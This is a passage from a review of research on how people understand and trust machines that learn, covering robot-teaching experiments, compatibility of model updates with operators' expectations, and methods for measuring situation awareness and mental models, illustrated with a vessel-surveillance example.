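The two questions about adaptation did not measure one thing consistently, so the last row means little. The robot made the smallest errors after people taught it with the headset and wristband, but only the screen raised trust significantly above the level for behaviour alone. With 12 participants this may be chance, but there is no sign that people trusted the robot more when it had learned better. Some participants found the headset heavy and uncomfortable, which could have lowered their ratings of everything else.

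The evidence that people understood what the robot had learned comes from these ratings. The study's "correct prediction" measure recorded which leg participants corrected, but both displays showed where the arm was heading, so participants could get this right by looking at a sphere. Nobody asked them to predict what the robot would do with a leg in a new place, or without the display. The study is therefore good evidence that showing a robot's intended positions helps people correct it, but weak evidence that it improves their mental models. Both displays showed the positions and the uncertainty together, so we can't tell how much the uncertainty signal helped.

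Other work in the review suggests that the type of display may matter less for noticing mistakes. In one experiment, people judging whether simulated robot movements were correct made as many errors with augmented reality as with a screen, although they preferred augmented reality.

### Marines who thought they had trained a robot

If watching a machine learn helps people understand it better, training it themselves might lead them to trust it more and monitor it less. In *This Is My Robot*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Yurkovich (2020) tested part of this idea in the field with 40 infantry Marines and a small tracked ground vehicle.

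All the Marines first played a video game in which they drove a simulated version of the vehicle through five lessons, such as moving along hallways and entering rooms. One group believed they were teaching the vehicle how to behave, and saw a diagram of a neural network that updated after each exercise. The other group believed they were learning what the vehicle could do. The real vehicle then searched a courtyard and a building while each Marine counted coloured blocks on another screen, to simulate a squad leader's other work.

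In fact, neither the vehicle nor the game learned anything. The game recorded no behaviour, and a hidden person drove the vehicle by remote control. For the "training" group, this driver watched each Marine play and copied four of the Marine's choices, including his speed and whether he inspected a suspicious box. For the other group, the vehicle behaved the same way every time.

Trust and performance on the counting task did not differ significantly between the groups. Trust averaged 4.79 out of 7 in the training group and 4.96 in the other group. Marines in both groups looked at the vehicle's video feed about 37 times. Before the search, 12 of the 19 who believed they had trained the vehicle chose its autonomous mode over remote control, compared with 9 of the other 21, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

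The training group spent longer on the game, about 19 minutes against 15. Yurkovich reports this difference as significant, but the p-value of 0.029 matches a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.06, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Even if the difference is real, it shows that the Marines took teaching seriously but doesn't show that they learned more about the vehicle.

The study tested whether believing that you trained a machine changes how much you trust it, and found no sign that it does. This doesn't show that learning feedback is ineffective, because the Marines received almost none. The diagram indicated that something was changing but not what the vehicle had supposedly learned, and the Marines first saw the behaviour they had taught during the live search. Yurkovich suggests that they may have watched the video feed partly to find out what it had learned. The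 study also didn't measure their mental models, and it had fewer than the 50 participants it had planned for.

In an earlier experiment that the thesis describes, Robert Gutzwiller and John Reeder had participants train software to plan searches, then compare plans from software that people had helped to train with plans from software that had learned alone. Participants chose the human-trained software's plans more often but trusted them less. However, those plans came from software that other participants had trained, so the experiment doesn't show how people feel about a machine they have trained themselves.

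### Recent experiments with teachers

A direct test would vary what teachers can see of a machine's learning, then ask them to predict what the machine will do in cases they have not seen. None of the experiments from 2025 and 2026 described here reports doing both. *Teaching is a Process* (2026) observes that research on mental models mostly concerns how people understand the task, while technical research on explanation mostly concerns the algorithm's steps. This division may help explain why such tests are missing here.

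In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) had 150 people teach a virtual robot to solve a puzzle. The robot had to fill a grid with tokens so that no row or column repeated a colour, shape or size. People taught it by showing it three tokens at a time. For example, three tokens of different colours taught it the rule about colours, and three blue tokens taught it the concept "blue". Participants also typed what they meant to teach, but the robot did not receive this text.

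All participants watched the robot try the puzzle after every fifth lesson. A third also received feedback on whether the robot had learned what they intended, a third found out only whether it had learned anything, and the rest received neither. The groups scored an average of 10.5, 9.5 and 8.9 out of 13, respectively. Feedback on intentions was clearly better than none. Its advantage over the simpler feedback was significant only in a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.10.

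The result makes sense, because the message "the robot has learned something" can reinforce a mistake. Someone who shows the robot three small tokens to teach "large" would see that message and carry on. But feedback on their intentions did not make people feel they understood the robot. When asked whether they had a correct mental model of how it learned, people who received this feedback averaged 2.1 out of 5, slightly below the other two groups. The paper's abstract still claims improved understanding, but this is an inference from better teaching.

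Designers who want to copy the feedback score should also check its formula. In one example, Richter and colleagues give a mismatch of 0.5 when the teacher means to teach shapes and colours but the robot learns only colours. Their formula gives 0 because it divides by the number of concepts learned, which is one. Dividing by the number of concepts the teacher intended gives 0.5.

*What Do You Think I Think?* (2026) inferred what teachers believed from when they stopped teaching. Participants taught an agent a rule by placing cards, and earned a bonus of up to one dollar that shrank the further they stopped from the moment the agent had learned the rule. A teacher who stopped too early overestimated what the agent had learned, and one who carried on too long underestimated it. One version of the agent chose its statements about what it had learned by modelling what the teacher already believed.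 This version reduced early attempts to stop, but the effect was only marginally significant.

Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, applied a similar idea to robots with several teachers. In one of their examples, a household robot learns to set the table. A family member teaches it about cutlery on Monday. On Thursday, somebody else teaches it where the mug goes, and then the first person returns and teaches the mug again. Her mental model of the robot was right on Monday, but she didn't see the Thursday lesson that made it out of date. Surveillance operators on different shifts have the same problem, because each sees only their own dismissals.

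The robot could summarize everything it believes, or it could tell each teacher what she is most likely to have missed. To work out what she missed, it records the lessons she gave and the statements she received, and infers from them what she probably thinks it knows. In one worked case, a teacher has missed a lesson that ruled out three-quarters of the remaining possibilities. A statement aimed at what she missed lets her rule out the same three-quarters, while a general summary lets her rule out only about 38%.

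In an experiment with 101 people who took turns with a simulated second teacher, the robot got closer to the correct preferences with targeted statements than with summaries or no statements. But when Mirenzi and Admoni counted only what the participants' own lessons contributed, targeted statements were better than none but not significantly better than summaries. Both results measure how well the robot learned, so they are only indirect evidence of what the teachers understood. The method also assumes that people absorb every statement and never forget their own lessons, which is unlikely after a long shift.

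Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, tested how well people could predict a robot's path. Thirty-nine people watched examples of two simulated robots and then predicted the path each would take in new layouts. One robot was a taxi that avoided mud, and the other could save energy by picking up a skateboard. During practice, one group only predicted the robot's path. A second group also explained their predictions, and a third corrected a wrong path and explained the error. Everyone took a test straight afterwards, and 30 returned for another 24 to 36 hours later.

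The three kinds of practice made no significant difference to either test. According to the abstract, explaining and correcting errors improved retention, but the differences in how much people remembered were not significant either. Because all three groups saw the same examples, the study can't show whether examples are better than no feedback. It also can't show whether examples help people keep up with a machine that is still learning, because the robots' behaviour was fixed.

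The type of robot did make a difference. On the first test, people predicted the taxi's behaviour much better than that of the skateboard robot, whose penalties and rewards were more finely balanced. Example behaviours may therefore be enough to convey a coarse rule but not a close trade-off. A few old cases could show the surveillance operator that the aid treats stopping at night as suspicious, but probably not how long an otherwise normal ship has to stop before the aid flags it.

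## Telling operators when retraining has changed the machine

After some months with the vessel aid, the surveillance operator knows fairly well which of its results she can accept and which she has to check. Then the developers retrain it. The new version makes fewer mistakes, but some are in cases she no longer checks. She may therefore do worse with it than with the old version until she learns where it makes mistakes.

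### Eight new mistakes

Suppose the developers run both versions of the aid on the same 100 past ships, none of which they used for training. The old version gets 70 ships right and the new one gets 90, but there are only 62 that both get right.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 62 | 8 | 70 |
| Old version wrong | 28 | 2 | 30 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

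Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, introduced a way to measure how well an update fits what people have learned from the previous version. Their compatibility score takes the cases the old version got right and gives the share that the new version also gets right:

compatibility score = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right = 62 / 70, or about 0.89

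An update that introduces no new errors scores 1. This update scores lower because the new version is wrong about eight ships that the old version got right.

What the operator has learned determines how much those eight matter. In the next table, she starts with a perfect mental model of the old version, so she accepts its 70 correct verdicts and checks the other 30, and any check she makes reveals the correct verdict.

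| Version | What she checks | Checks | Mistakes that get past her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | The 30 ships the old version gets wrong | 30 | 0 |
| New | The same 30 ships | 30 | 8 |
| New | Nothing | 0 | 10 |
| New | The 10 ships the new version gets wrong | 10 | 0 |

Retraining cut the aid's mistakes by two-thirds. But if the operator keeps her old habits, her 30 checks will catch only two of the remaining mistakes, and eight will get past her, up from zero.

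Telling her that accuracy rose from 70% to 90% would be true but misleading. She could take it to mean that she can safely check less, and she would have no reason to look again at the eight ships, which she already accepts without checking. New errors of this kind do the most harm to operators who had learned the old version best. An operator who had always accepted every verdict would benefit from the same update, making 10 mistakes instead of 30.

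A score of 0.89 is also less impressive than it sounds. If the two versions' mistakes were unrelated, the new version would be right about 90% of the ships that the old one got right, giving a score of 0.90. With these accuracies, the score can't fall below 60/70, or 0.86, because the new version makes only ten mistakes in total. Developers should therefore report the number of new errors alongside the score.

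The score also counts every case equally. If all eight new errors were on small boats that the operator checks anyway, they would do no harm. Bansal and colleagues call an update "locally compatible" with a person's mental model if the new version is right in every case where the old version was right and the person trusted it. Developers seldom know what each operator trusts, but they can calculate the score separately for groups such as large ships, where most operators have learned to accept the machine's answers. They should also separate missed smugglers from false alarms, since a new miss would usually be worse than a new false alarm.

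### The box-sorting experiment

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal and colleagues, 2019) used an online game to test whether new errors disrupt people. Workers recruited online judged whether boxes were defective, with help from an aid called Marvin. For each box, they could accept Marvin's answer or press "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16.

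The game assigned the true answers at random, so nobody could become good at judging boxes. But Marvin's mistakes followed a rule, such as being wrong about every blue square. Marvin was 80% accurate at first, so someone who always accepted its answers would earn an average of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per box, and workers could make money only by learning when to trust it.

After 75 of the 150 boxes, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For one group, its errors still followed the same rule. For a second group, the rule became narrower, so that Marvin might now be wrong only about small blue squares, for example, and it made no new errors. For a third group, the new rule included boxes that Marvin used to get right. The rules for the second and third groups both went from two features to three, so a difference between these groups can't be due to a longer rule.

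When an update made Marvin more accurate but introduced new errors, workers did worse than they would have with no update. Their performance dropped after the change and then settled as they learned the new rule. Updates without new errors improved performance.

The payments made new errors costly. Someone who knew Marvin's rule perfectly could earn 3.2 cents per box before the update and 3.4 cents after it, a gain of at most 0.2 cents per box. Each new error that a worker accepted turned a gain of 4 cents into a loss of 16. In a job where mistakes do less harm, the same update could be worth having from the first day. On the other hand, the workers saw the result of every decision immediately, and Marvin's errors followed a simple rule. An operator who waits weeks to learn whether a ship was smuggling would probably take much longer to recover from an update.

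### Retraining with a penalty for new errors

Ordinary retraining ignores the old version's record. Developers adjust the new model to minimize a "loss", which for a single case is commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 30%, the loss is −ln 0.3, or about 1.2. (The shorter paper prints the formula without its minus sign, which anyone implementing it would have to restore.)

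Bansal and colleagues add a second term, which they call dissonance:

new loss = L + λ × D

L is the ordinary loss. D equals L if the old version got the case right, and zero if it got it wrong. The developers choose λ, which sets the extra penalty for new errors. With λ at 2, the case above has a loss of 1.2 if the old version got it wrong and about 3.6 if the old version got it right. Training therefore gives three times as much weight to every case the old version got right, which operators may have learned to leave to the machine.

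They also tried training the new model to copy the old model's probabilities, either everywhere or only where the old model was right. Both did worse than the penalty for new errors, and copying everywhere also pushes the new model to repeat the old one's mistakes.

For a more realistic test, they simulated updates to classifiers that predicted whether convicts would reoffend, whether patients would die in hospital and whether borrowers would repay. For each task, they used two types of model, training a first classifier on 200 examples and a second on 5,000. Without the penalty, the second classifier was better at ranking cases by risk in all six combinations of task and model type, but the compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76.

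A more accurate version can score as low as 0.40 only if the old one was right in at most 62.5% of cases, because otherwise it would add more errors than it could correct. The paper reports how well the classifiers ranked cases, not how many they got right, so the second one may have ranked cases better without being right more often. Going from 200 examples to 5,000 is also a bigger change than most retrainings make, so a typical retraining may preserve more of the old behaviour.

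With the penalty, the first gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly, while pushing the score towards 1 reduced it more. Developers can train several versions with different values of λ and choose among them. A sensible first step is to look for where accuracy starts to fall noticeably.

The researchers wrote Marvin's error rules for the game by hand, and they tested the penalty on data without any users. The results support the claims that new errors hurt people's performance and that a penalty can reduce these errors, but nobody in these experiments worked with a model trained with the penalty.

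### How people notice a changed machine

Operators are slow to revise their estimate of a machine's accuracy from results alone, and they may never see some changes. In a formal argument about language models, *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that people who rarely gave the old model a certain kind of request may not change their behaviour at once when a new model handles it better. Similarly, an operator who has stopped looking at the aid's verdicts on small boats would not see that those verdicts had improved.

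Showing people the change can help, depending on which cases they see. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected a software agent that crossed a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. After each of five rounds, the system chose a replacement, the pre-trained agent that best matched the corrections. One group only read a notice that the agent had changed. The other three watched the old and new agents side by side and chose which to keep. One of these groups saw the agents on the board they had just corrected, one on a random board, and one on the board where the two agents' scores differed most.

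The researchers counted a choice as correct if the chosen agent had the higher average score over 18 boards. When the new agent was worse, people who saw the board with the biggest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for those who saw the familiar board. The lower figure is below chance, even though the researchers had warned everyone that updates could do harm.

The familiar board was probably misleading because the system had picked the new agent to fit corrections made on that board, so the agent could look better there even if it was worse elsewhere. Developers would make the same mistake if they demonstrated the retrained vessel aid on the complaints that had prompted the retraining. Participants were still about equally satisfied with the two kinds of demonstration, and they rated the familiar board higher for showing how their feedback had changed the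 agent.

This is the most useful experiment here on communicating an update, but its main tests appear to count each of a participant's choices, up to five per person, as a separate observation, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The group that read only a notice could not reject an update, so the study can't show how well a notice helps people judge one. Showing the board with the biggest difference can also mislead people if the new version is slightly better in most situations and much worse in one. Showing several boards, some where the new version does better and some where it does worse, would reduce that risk.

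People may also judge an update by its explanations. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) asked participants to decide whether mushrooms were poisonous or whether borrowers would default, with advice from a model. Halfway through, the model's explanations changed by different amounts for different groups, while its recommendations were the same for every group. Participants noticed the changes, but the changes had no reliable effect on how often they took the advice. In the loan task, which they knew something about, their trust and satisfaction depended on whether the new explanations fitted what they already believed, partly because they thought the model's accuracy had changed. A more sensible-sounding explanation after retraining is therefore a poor sign that the new version deserves more trust.

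Vehicle makers already send over-the-air software updates that can change how a car steers or brakes. In the dissertation *Driver’s mental model assessment on ADAS after over-the-air updates*, Kim (2024) studied what helps drivers understand an updated system. Features that stayed the same helped, while those that conflicted with the old system made the new one harder to understand. This fits the box-sorting results. Trying a system that controlled part of the driving improved drivers' understanding but not necessarily their confidence, whereas trying a collision warning system made them more confident without improving their understanding. Letting operators get used to a new version by themselves may therefore be risky, especially if the part that changed rarely comes into play.

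### Comparing the remedies

Developers can constrain the update, describe the cases it changed, let operators practise on those cases, or ask operators to check the machine more closely for a while. The studies here provide different amounts of evidence for each option.

| Remedy | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Constrain the update | Bansal and colleagues tested hand-made updates on people and the training penalty on data | Can cost accuracy if taken too far |
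| Describe or show the changed cases | Solomon and colleagues tested side-by-side demonstrations in a simple game | The changes may have no pattern that people can use |
| Practise on the changed cases | Kim found mixed effects from trying a new system, without a test of practice on selected cases | Takes operators' time after every update |
| Check more closely for a time | None of these studies tested it | Random checks may miss rare new errors |

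For the second remedy, Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, suggests "update cards" that list a new version's performance, changes in its training data and its new limits. Hatherley also doubts that they would help much, because they describe the model in general while the user has to decide about one case. Another suggestion is software that explains why the current version gives one answer when the previous version gave another in a similar case. Such explanations would only approximate the model's reasoning, and they could make people too confident in wrong answers. These are arguments, not experimental results, but the objection to general descriptions seems right. A notice should describe groups of cases that the operator can recognize and what she should do about them. For the vessel aid, it could read:

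"Version 5 replaces version 4 on Monday. In tests on 1,000 ships, it got 900 right, up from 700 for version 4. It got 280 ships right that version 4 had got wrong, mostly small boats at night. It also got 80 ships wrong that version 4 had got right, mostly large ships at anchor. Operators should check every verdict on a large ship at anchor."

Writing the last two sentences may be difficult. Bansal and colleagues warn that it is often impossible to summarize the differences between two versions in terms people understand. They add that frequent updates would make it impractical to keep retraining users, and that one update can change a great many cases. Constraining the update helps because it leaves fewer changes to describe. With only eight new errors to examine, developers could also find a pattern that arose by chance, so they should confirm it on more ships before telling operators to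 act on it.

Developers also have to decide which updates to announce. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, argue that reporting every change would overload users, while reporting none would leave them relying on a system that no longer behaves as they expect. They propose setting thresholds in advance and telling each group of users about changes that cross them. For the vessel aid, one threshold could be two new errors per 100 large ships. Smaller changes would go into a log that supervisors can read. They also point out that available information can still be useless to the person who needs it, as when a doctor has no time to read update documents during acute care. The notice should therefore appear where the operator works, and the instruction about anchored ships should be repeated beside each anchored ship.

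Practice should mix newly wrong cases with newly right and unchanged ones. An operator who practised only on the 80 new errors might conclude that the new version was bad at everything. The mix would also need a correction, such as telling her how common each kind of case is at sea, or she could take the practice set as a fair sample.

Checking more closely for a while is useful when developers can't describe the changes. In the example, the machine is now wrong about 8 of the 70 ships that the operator used to accept, or about one in nine. If she checks 25 such ships at random, she has about a 95% chance of finding at least one new error. At ten minutes per check, that takes a little over four hours. If the machine were newly wrong about only one in 100, she would need about 300 checks for the same chance, and a single error would still not show her the pattern.

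She could use the time better if the developers kept the old version running in the background and marked the ships on which the two versions give different verdicts. Because each verdict is either "suspicious" or "harmless", exactly one version is right whenever they differ, which happens for 28 + 8 = 36 ships in 100. Checking those 36 would catch all eight new errors and leave only the two mistakes that both versions make. That is six more checks than she made before the update, but she could drop most of them as she learned where the new version had improved. This calculation assumes that current traffic resembles the test ships, so a designer should try the method out before relying on it.

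If a system learns continuously, developers can save a copy at regular intervals, run each copy on the same test cases, and notify operators when its results differ from those of the last announced copy by more than the threshold. *A Network Analysis Approach to Quantifying Changes in ADAS from Over-the-Air Updates* (2023) similarly measures how much an update changes a driver assistance system, because drivers may need further education after a substantial change.

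### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, whose intended purpose affects people's safety or rights. As adopted in 2024, Article 13 requires providers of these systems to supply instructions for use that cover, among other things, the system's accuracy and any performance changes the provider had planned when the system was first assessed. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, because amendments have moved them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, according to the National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The amendments are recent, so developers should check the current text.

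The Act also requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which Ferrario and Hatherley explain is a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Many retrainings would not meet this definition but would still change which outputs people should rely on. The vessel update could be one of them, if the developers had planned for retraining and overall accuracy stayed within the assessed range.

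In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical software get certain updates approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Ferrario and Hatherley describe the framework as combining a list of expected changes, methods for making them safely, and monitoring of real-world performance. The plan is mainly an agreement between the manufacturer and the regulator. Because the FDA can approve a kind of retraining years before it happens, a clinician who had read the plan would still need a separate notice on the day the software changed.

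## Measuring what operators understand

On the morning the vessel aid is retrained, the surveillance operator gets a notice about the new version. An evaluator can't tell from the notice alone whether she understood it or will remember it when an anchored tanker appears on her screen. The evaluator has to measure what she knows, and different measures can give very different results for the same operator.

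### What each measure can show

| Measure | Question it answers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating | How far does she feel she can depend on the aid? | Whether the aid deserves it |
| Situation awareness score | Does she know what is happening now, including what the aid is doing? | False beliefs that don't matter in this scenario |
| Mental-model test | Does she know what the aid can do, how it works and when it fails? | Whether she uses this knowledge under pressure |
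| Task performance | Did she make good decisions? | Whether she understood the aid or was lucky |

Suppose the operator works a quiet shift in which every ship is large. She trusts the aid, knows where each ship is heading and makes no mistakes. She also wrongly believes the aid is as good with dinghies as with tankers. Only a test of her mental model would reveal this belief before a dinghy arrives.

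Measures of trust and of mental models have also given different results in experiments with drivers. *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) found that drivers' mental models of the cruise control influenced how they reacted when it failed, but their trust in it did not. After the failure, their mental models were more accurate but their trust had not changed. A trust questionnaire alone would not have explained the drivers' reactions or shown what they had learned.

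Trust can even be higher when awareness is lower. *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents* found that happy drivers, and drivers with a reliable agent, had more affective trust in the agent. But happy drivers correctly answered only 40% of the questions about the meaning of the traffic situation, compared with 65% for drivers in a neutral mood. The agent's reliability made almost no difference to these scores.

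### Freezing the task

Buyers of new systems often require them to maintain or improve situation awareness. Yet Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, points out that testers have no single standard way to measure it. Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, found 38 tools in 14 earlier reviews, which together covered at least 477 studies. They recommend the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed, as the best current practice. It works as follows:

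1. The evaluator analyses the operator's task and lists what she needs to know at each of Endsley's three levels.
2. The evaluator turns the list into questions with answers that are clearly right or wrong.
3. The operator works through a realistic scenario in a simulator. At moments she cannot predict, the evaluator freezes it and blanks the screens.
4. She answers a set of questions about the situation as it was at the freeze.
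5. The evaluator compares her answers with the simulator's records, or with the answers of experts who had full information.
6. The evaluator calculates the percentage of right answers for each level, or for each question.

The last step matters because a total score can hide where the problem is. An operator who scores 90% at level 1 and 40% at level 2 has seen the right things but misunderstood them, so she probably needs a clearer explanation, not a brighter display.

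The timing of questions also matters. In *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations*, questions appeared on military staff's screens at two set times each day of an exercise. This kept the interruptions manageable, but staff who worked out the times could have prepared for the questions. The researchers also had to know in advance what would happen in the exercise to write questions about it.

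Moens and colleagues report that SAGAT detected an expected difference, such as one between novices and experts, in 85.5% of 152 studies and in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended. The other studies took shortcuts, such as freezing the task only once or twice or adding all the answers together.

One objection to SAGAT is that it tests memory, because the operator can no longer see her screens. The evidence in the review does not show a link between SAGAT scores and working memory. Another is that freezes disrupt the task, and the reviews differ on whether they do. Freezes are impractical in real operations because the ships can't be stopped.

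There is also little evidence on whether SAGAT scores are reliable. In one study of nursing students, Cronbach's alpha, which measures how strongly answers to different questions correlate, ranged from 0.37 to 0.72. Researchers usually want at least 0.70. A low alpha isn't necessarily a fault in SAGAT, because an operator can know which radar feed is down without knowing where the tanker is going, and a good set of questions should reveal that.

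### Questions about what the machine has learned

Standard SAGAT questions cover the traffic, the weather or the aircraft, so an evaluator testing learning feedback has to add questions about the machine's learning. According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, a question should be clear, relevant to the operator's awareness, free of subjective judgement and easy to score. The examples below for the vessel aid are invented, so an evaluator would need to try them out first. They assume a display that marks ships of a kind that was rare in the aid's training data, and ships for which its old and new versions give different outputs.

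| Level | Question at the freeze | How to mark the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | Which ships on this map did the aid mark as rare in its training data? | Simulator's record of the marks |
| 1. Perception | On which ships did the old and new versions give different verdicts? | Log of both versions |
| 2. Comprehension | The aid's models agree about this wooden boat, but it is marked as rare. Does their agreement make the verdict safe to accept unchecked? | No, because all the models learned from the same few examples |
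| 2. Comprehension | Which of these four verdicts falls in a group where the new version makes more mistakes than the old one? | Test results for both versions |
| 3. Projection | Two of these ships will anchor in the next ten minutes. For which ships will you then need to check the verdict, under the notice for this version? | Script of the scenario, read with the notice |
| 3. Projection | You dismiss this flag now. Will the aid treat the next similar boat differently today? | No, because it changes only when the developers retrain it |

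Some of these questions also draw on the operator's mental model. She can't answer the last one by looking at the map, and her answer would still be useful the next day. If she gets it wrong, the evaluator should find out whether she never knew how the aid learns or knew but failed to apply it. A short knowledge test outside the scenario can show which.

Asking questions can also change the understanding being measured. An operator who has to name the marked ships at the first freeze will pay more attention to the marks afterwards. Evaluators should therefore ask the same questions of operators with and without the new feedback, and analyze the answers from the first freeze separately.

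### Asking during the task or afterwards

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the task keeps running and the screens stay on. The evaluator tells the operator that a question is waiting, and the operator accepts it when she is ready. The evaluator records whether her answer is right and how long she took. If two operators both correctly name the ships on which the versions disagree, one in three seconds and the other in nine, the faster one probably knew the answer or where to find it.

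Whether letting people look up the answer is a weakness, as some critics think, depends on the job. An operator who can find the aid's version number in two seconds doesn't need to memorise it, but she does need to remember that anchored tankers are now a problem, or she won't think to look.

A bigger problem is that operators can postpone questions. If they accept them only in quiet moments, the test leaves out the busy moments when they are most likely to lose track of what is happening. SPAM scores also correlate with workload, so a slow answer may only mean that the operator was busy. Moens and colleagues report that SPAM detected expected differences in 64% of studies, and that 6 of 15 studies found it harmed performance or raised workload, compared with none of 11 for SAGAT.

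The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is much cheaper, since it asks operators to rate themselves after the task. In the common ten-item version, they use scales from 1 to 7. Three items concern the demands of the situation, such as its complexity, four the attention the operator could supply, and three her understanding. The evaluator adds up each group and calculates:

SART score = understanding − (demand − supply)

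Suppose an operator rates her understanding at 15 and her supply of attention at 18 on each of two shifts. On a quiet night she rates demand at 6, so her score is 15 − (6 − 18) = 27. On a busy morning she rates demand at 15, so her score is 15 − (15 − 18) = 18. Her score falls by a third even though she rated her understanding the same on both shifts.

An operator may also misjudge how much she understood. If she never noticed the retraining, she has no reason to lower her rating. Moens and colleagues report that most studies found no significant correlation between SART and the two question-based methods, and that self-ratings seem to reflect confidence and workload. People who have done well also tend to rate their awareness higher, even if they succeeded by luck. Ratings of whether people understood a robot's learning, as in the chair-assembly study, call for the same caution. Self-ratings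 can still be useful alongside a test, because an operator who is confident and wrong needs help more urgently than one who knows she is unsure.

Researchers have also looked for measures that need no questions. Eye tracking can show that the operator looked at the notice about version 5, but not that she understood it. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) recorded brain activity using two methods, with 24 and 29 people, to see whether it could replace freezes. Moens and colleagues found only three earlier studies of electrical brain activity. All three reported positive correlations with question-based scores, which is encouraging but not enough evidence to judge a display by. Even a good brain signal would show that awareness had dropped but not what the operator had missed.

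### Testing the mental model directly

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work that divides people's mental models of an AI into what it knows, what it will do in a particular case and how it behaves overall. An evaluator can test whether operators know what the machine will do in a particular case by asking them to predict it, and can test the other two by asking them to state the machine's limits and explain its behaviour.

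An evaluator could test understanding by asking operators for explanations, as Mauro and colleagues did with airline pilots. For example, the evaluator could show the surveillance operator a ship that the aid wrongly cleared and ask her why the aid cleared it. Two markers should score her answer without knowing which display she had used. Explanations show how someone reasons, but they favour people who write well. An operator may also know from experience which flags to doubt without being able to say why.

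To test whether operators know the aid's limits, the evaluator can ask an open question, such as "When should you check the aid's verdict?", or have them mark a list of statements as true or false. The open question is harder to score but closer to the job, where operators have to remember limits, such as anchored ships, without a list. The evaluator should ask it first because the list gives away answers. The list should include conditions that the aid handles well, so that an operator can't get full marks by calling everything a limit.

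Asking an operator to predict the aid's performance is the measure of understanding closest to the decision she has to make. The evaluator shows her new cases and asks whether the aid will get each one right. If she has already seen the cases, the test measures her memory of them instead of her understanding.

The evaluator also has to decide whether to show her the aid's verdict before she predicts. If she sees "harmless" beside a ship that she thinks is smuggling, she will predict that the aid is wrong because of what she knows about smugglers, even if she knows nothing about the aid. Hiding the verdict and showing only the vessel, its track and the weather gives a purer test of her mental model, but showing the verdict is more realistic. An evaluator with enough cases could do both and report the results separately.

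People's understanding can fade or grow after the first test, so one test isn't enough. Carney and colleagues repeated their assessment of car owners after 2, 4, 8, 16 and about 26 weeks, with shorter gaps at the start, when people were likely to learn fastest. For a machine that learns, it would make sense to restart this schedule with each new version and use fresh cases each time.

### Why one percentage is not enough

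Suppose the evaluator tests operators on 40 ships before the retraining. The aid gets 28 right, its usual 70%, and 12 wrong. The first operator always predicts success. The second tries to tell the cases apart, and the third distrusts the aid completely.

| | Always predicts success | Tells cases apart | Always predicts failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes foreseen, out of 28 | 28 (100%) | 22 (79%) | 0 (0%) |
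| Failures foreseen, out of 12 | 0 (0%) | 9 (75%) | 12 (100%) |
| All correct predictions, out of 40 | 28 (70%) | 31 (77.5%) | 12 (30%) |

The second operator's overall score is only 7.5 points higher than the first's, but the first did not foresee any of the aid's failures. If operators checked only the ships on which they expected the aid to fail, and every check revealed the truth, the first would let 12 mistakes through and the second 3. The second would make 15 checks, 6 of them unnecessary.

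The share of failures foreseen isn't enough on its own either. The third operator scores perfectly on it, but she would check all 40 ships and so gain nothing from the aid. An evaluator therefore has to report both rates, and can average them if a single number is needed. The average is 50% for the first and third operators, who don't distinguish between cases, and about 77% for the second.

An overall score also depends on how often the aid is right. Someone who always predicts success would score 90% with an aid that is right 90% of the time. If the aid became more accurate, their score would rise and they would seem to have learned, even if their understanding had not changed.

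Even the second operator's 75% is uncertain, because 9 out of 12 gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 91%. The evaluator could narrow this interval by including more failures than the operator would normally see, but should then tell her that the mix is unusual. Otherwise, an operator who correctly expects the aid to be right in 70% of cases would predict too many successes.

### Estimating what people believe about an AI

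A set of right and wrong predictions shows how accurate an operator's beliefs are but doesn't say much about their structure. She might think of the aid as generally good, or as good at some things and bad at others. Kelly and colleagues used item response theory to tell such beliefs apart. The method comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In its basic form:

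expected score = f(ability − difficulty)

A common choice for f gives the chance of a right answer as 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)). The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 73% when ability is one unit higher.

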